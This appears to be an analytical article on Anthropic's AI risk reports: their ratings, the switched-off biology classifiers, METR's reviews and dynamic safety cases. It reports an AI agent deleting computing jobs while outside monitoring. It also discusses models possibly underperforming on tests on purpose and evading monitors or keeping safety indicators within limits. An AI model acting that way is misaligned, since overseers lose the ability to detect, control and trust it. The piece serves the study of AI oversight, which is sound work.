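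The same problem affects the argument that someone would prevent the harm. Anthropic reasoned that a model would usually have to try many times to do serious damage inside the company, and that people would notice at least one attempt and stop the rest. If the model makes 20 attempts and people have an independent 20% chance of noticing each, they will notice at least one about 99% of the time. But if there is a 10% chance that the model can reliably avoid notice, the chance that people miss every attempt rises from about 1% to about 11%.

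The August report describes an AI agent that deleted many computing jobs while working outside the company's monitoring. Staff did notice, as this argument predicts, but only because the jobs were already gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this.

The evidence for the claim is mainly that the models performed poorly on tests. In the April update, for instance, Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could reason without revealing its reasoning, keep secrets and act carefully when it mattered. Poor results are some evidence of weak covert capabilities. But a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and underperform on purpose, so the tests are least reliable in the case that contributes most of the risk. Anthropic lists as limitations of the report that the models might have stronger covert capabilities,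 and might recognise evaluations more often, than it believes. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less true as models improve.

### Raising a rating without changing the argument

The simplest defence of rating a risk "low" after publishing an argument that it is "very low" is that the argument may be wrong, and the rating has to cover that possibility. Suppose Anthropic's argument, if sound, implies a risk of 1 in 10,000, and the risk is 1 in 100 if the argument has a serious flaw. With a 5% chance of a flaw, the overall risk is about 6 in 10,000. If the incidents raise the chance of a flaw to 20%, the overall risk rises to about 21 in 10,000, even though the argument itself hasn't changed.

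The incidents were good grounds for raising the rating from "very low" to "low". They surprised Anthropic, some had gone unnoticed for months, and the company had not yet studied the institute's transcripts. Mowshowitz agreed with the new rating and said he would have chosen "low" even if he had accepted all the claims. He also noticed that one of the claims already required that rating, because Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts. If "low" means the same thing in both places, the arguments did not support "very low" in the first place.

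The objection is that general uncertainty gives readers nothing to check. If Anthropic had lowered its confidence in a particular claim, a critic could ask whether the change was large enough, and the company would know what evidence might reverse it. It is hard to say when a precautionary increase should end. The new rating of "low" also combines an estimate with a margin for caution. If the next report gives "low" again, readers will not know whether the estimate itself has risen to "low" or the rating still includes the margin.

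Part of Anthropic's doubt was about its claim that ordinary training would not produce severe hidden misalignment by accident. Its evidence included models it had trained to misbehave on purpose, whose misbehaviour was easy to detect. Anthropic became less confident in the claim after the attack on Hugging Face.

On balance the increase was justified, but Anthropic could have explained more of it. The incidents are most relevant to how soon people notice unwanted behaviour, so the company could have lowered its confidence that someone would prevent the harm, and kept the general margin for doubts it could not tie to a specific assumption. The labels may not deserve as much argument as they have received. The ai.rud.is post calls them the least interesting part of the report and finds the descriptions of specific failures more useful, because outsiders can test those against later events.

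### The safeguard that was switched off

Anthropic made a different kind of revision to its rating for help with known chemical and biological weapons. To guard against this kind of misuse, Anthropic uses classifiers, which are AI systems that block dangerous requests and responses. From May 2025 until April 2026, the blocking classifiers for biology were off for all the contractors who give feedback on Claude's answers. According to the post on ai.rud.is, this involved about 133 million exchanges and about 50,000 contractors, whom only their own employers had vetted. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the log of what they would have flagged, so no alert could reveal the gap.

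Anthropic retrospectively raised its rating for the period, though not above "low", because the original rating had wrongly assumed that the safeguard classifiers were on. The revision did not involve an advance in AI or a new theory of misuse. As with the multiplication error in the phishing example, the correction applies to every earlier assessment that made the same assumption.

The risk from such a gap depends on the share of dangerous requests that go through it, which may be much larger than its share of ordinary traffic. Suppose classifiers stop 95% of the dangerous requests they check. If 1% of dangerous requests come through a route with no classifiers, the share that gets an answer rises from 5% to about 6%. If people with bad intentions discover the route and send 20% of their requests through it, the share rises to 24%.

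Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts it still held. Apart from exchanges in which testers were deliberately probing for weaknesses, the search flagged 62, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. It also argued that a would-be attacker would need repeated help over weeks, not a handful of exchanges. The contractors' prolonged access weakens this argument. The 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each, though most were presumably assigned tasks.

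The search is evidence that little or no harm occurred, but it does not show that the original rating was right, because the rating was about what could have happened. Nuclear analysts make the same distinction when they recalculate the risk for months when a pump was broken, even though no accident followed.

### Who reviewed the reports

The pilot had the most orderly review. Anthropic (2025) completed the main draft on 20 August and gave it to METR and to its internal Stress-Testing Team. Both reviewers could read the redacted passages, and Anthropic asked them whether the redactions were appropriate. It then edited the draft in response to their reviews, mostly to clarify the situation at the time, and published it with both reviews in October.

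METR published its review of the Opus 4.6 report a month after the report came out. METR (2026) drew on public evidence, including its own measurements of Claude's time horizon, and on material that Anthropic had not published. The review's two versions covered the 11 February and 3 March texts of the report. In the April update, Anthropic wrote that its Stress-Testing Team had the redacted text and that some external reviewers would receive it.

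The Long-Term Benefit Trust did not request an external review of the August report, and Mowshowitz recommended that it request one next time. The report included a review by Claude, which questioned whether Anthropic's training had made its alignment tests less informative. An AI reviewer may well catch mistakes that people miss, but Claude is the system under assessment, so its opinion deserves trust only if it is not concealing anything. Its review therefore depends on the same claim about covert capabilities that much of the report relies on.

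METR reviewed the misalignment section more than nine weeks after publication. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither, and METR's conclusions did not change during the publication process. Mowshowitz summarises METR's position as questioning the methodology but agreeing that the risk was low.

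A reviewer who sees only a report can test its logic but cannot find incidents it omits. This is one argument for embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a company and can examine its records and question its staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having embedded assessors in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to their review before Anthropic announced new terms for independent evaluators, so they did not have the access those terms describe.

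METR had much more access for its work on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The main dispute is still over who controls publication. An assessor may read everything and still be unable to show outsiders why they should believe the result, as happened when Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment in November. But giving an assessor access can help even before anyone publishes. Anthropic found the January break-in because it was assembling transcripts for METR, after its own scan a few weeks earlier had missed it.

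### Dynamic safety cases

All these revisions depended on someone deciding that an event was serious enough to reopen the assessment. In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed a more systematic approach in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers in other industries usually write one before they release a product and seldom update it. Cârlan and colleagues suggested linking the claims in a safety case to indicators that the developer measures continuously, a practice borrowed from the self-driving car industry. If an indicator crosses a preset limit, software flags the claim that depends on it, and any conclusions based on that claim, for people to review. The paper demonstrates this on a safety case about AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

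Suppose Anthropic had committed to reviewing its overall rating, and its claim that someone would prevent harm, whenever a break-in took more than a week to discover. The January incident took about seven months to discover, so it would have triggered the review immediately, and readers could have seen exactly why.

But the breach would have registered only in August, when Anthropic found the incident. The classifier gap would have made an indicator that counted flagged exchanges drop to zero, which looks like perfect safety unless the developer also checks that the counter is working. If the claim about covert capabilities were false, that would be even harder to detect, because a model able to undermine its developer's checks might keep the indicators within their limits. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the initial argument has to be right, particularly for severe risks, because monitoring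 cannot make up for a bad one.

Anthropic's April update has a section on observations that could change the risk rating, and the May revision of the company's policy refined how it updates the assessment of a single model between scheduled reports. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July also sets procedures for the timing of external reviews and for reviewers' access. In August, however, Anthropic raised the rating in a scheduled report, based on a judgement about overall uncertainty rather than a limit it had fixed beforehand.

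Mowshowitz doubts that fixed limits would bind a developer in practice. He expects a developer to change or get around a limit if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as over the limit even when it isn't. He would let a developer relax a limit on good evidence, but wants much stronger grounds when a model is already about to cross it.
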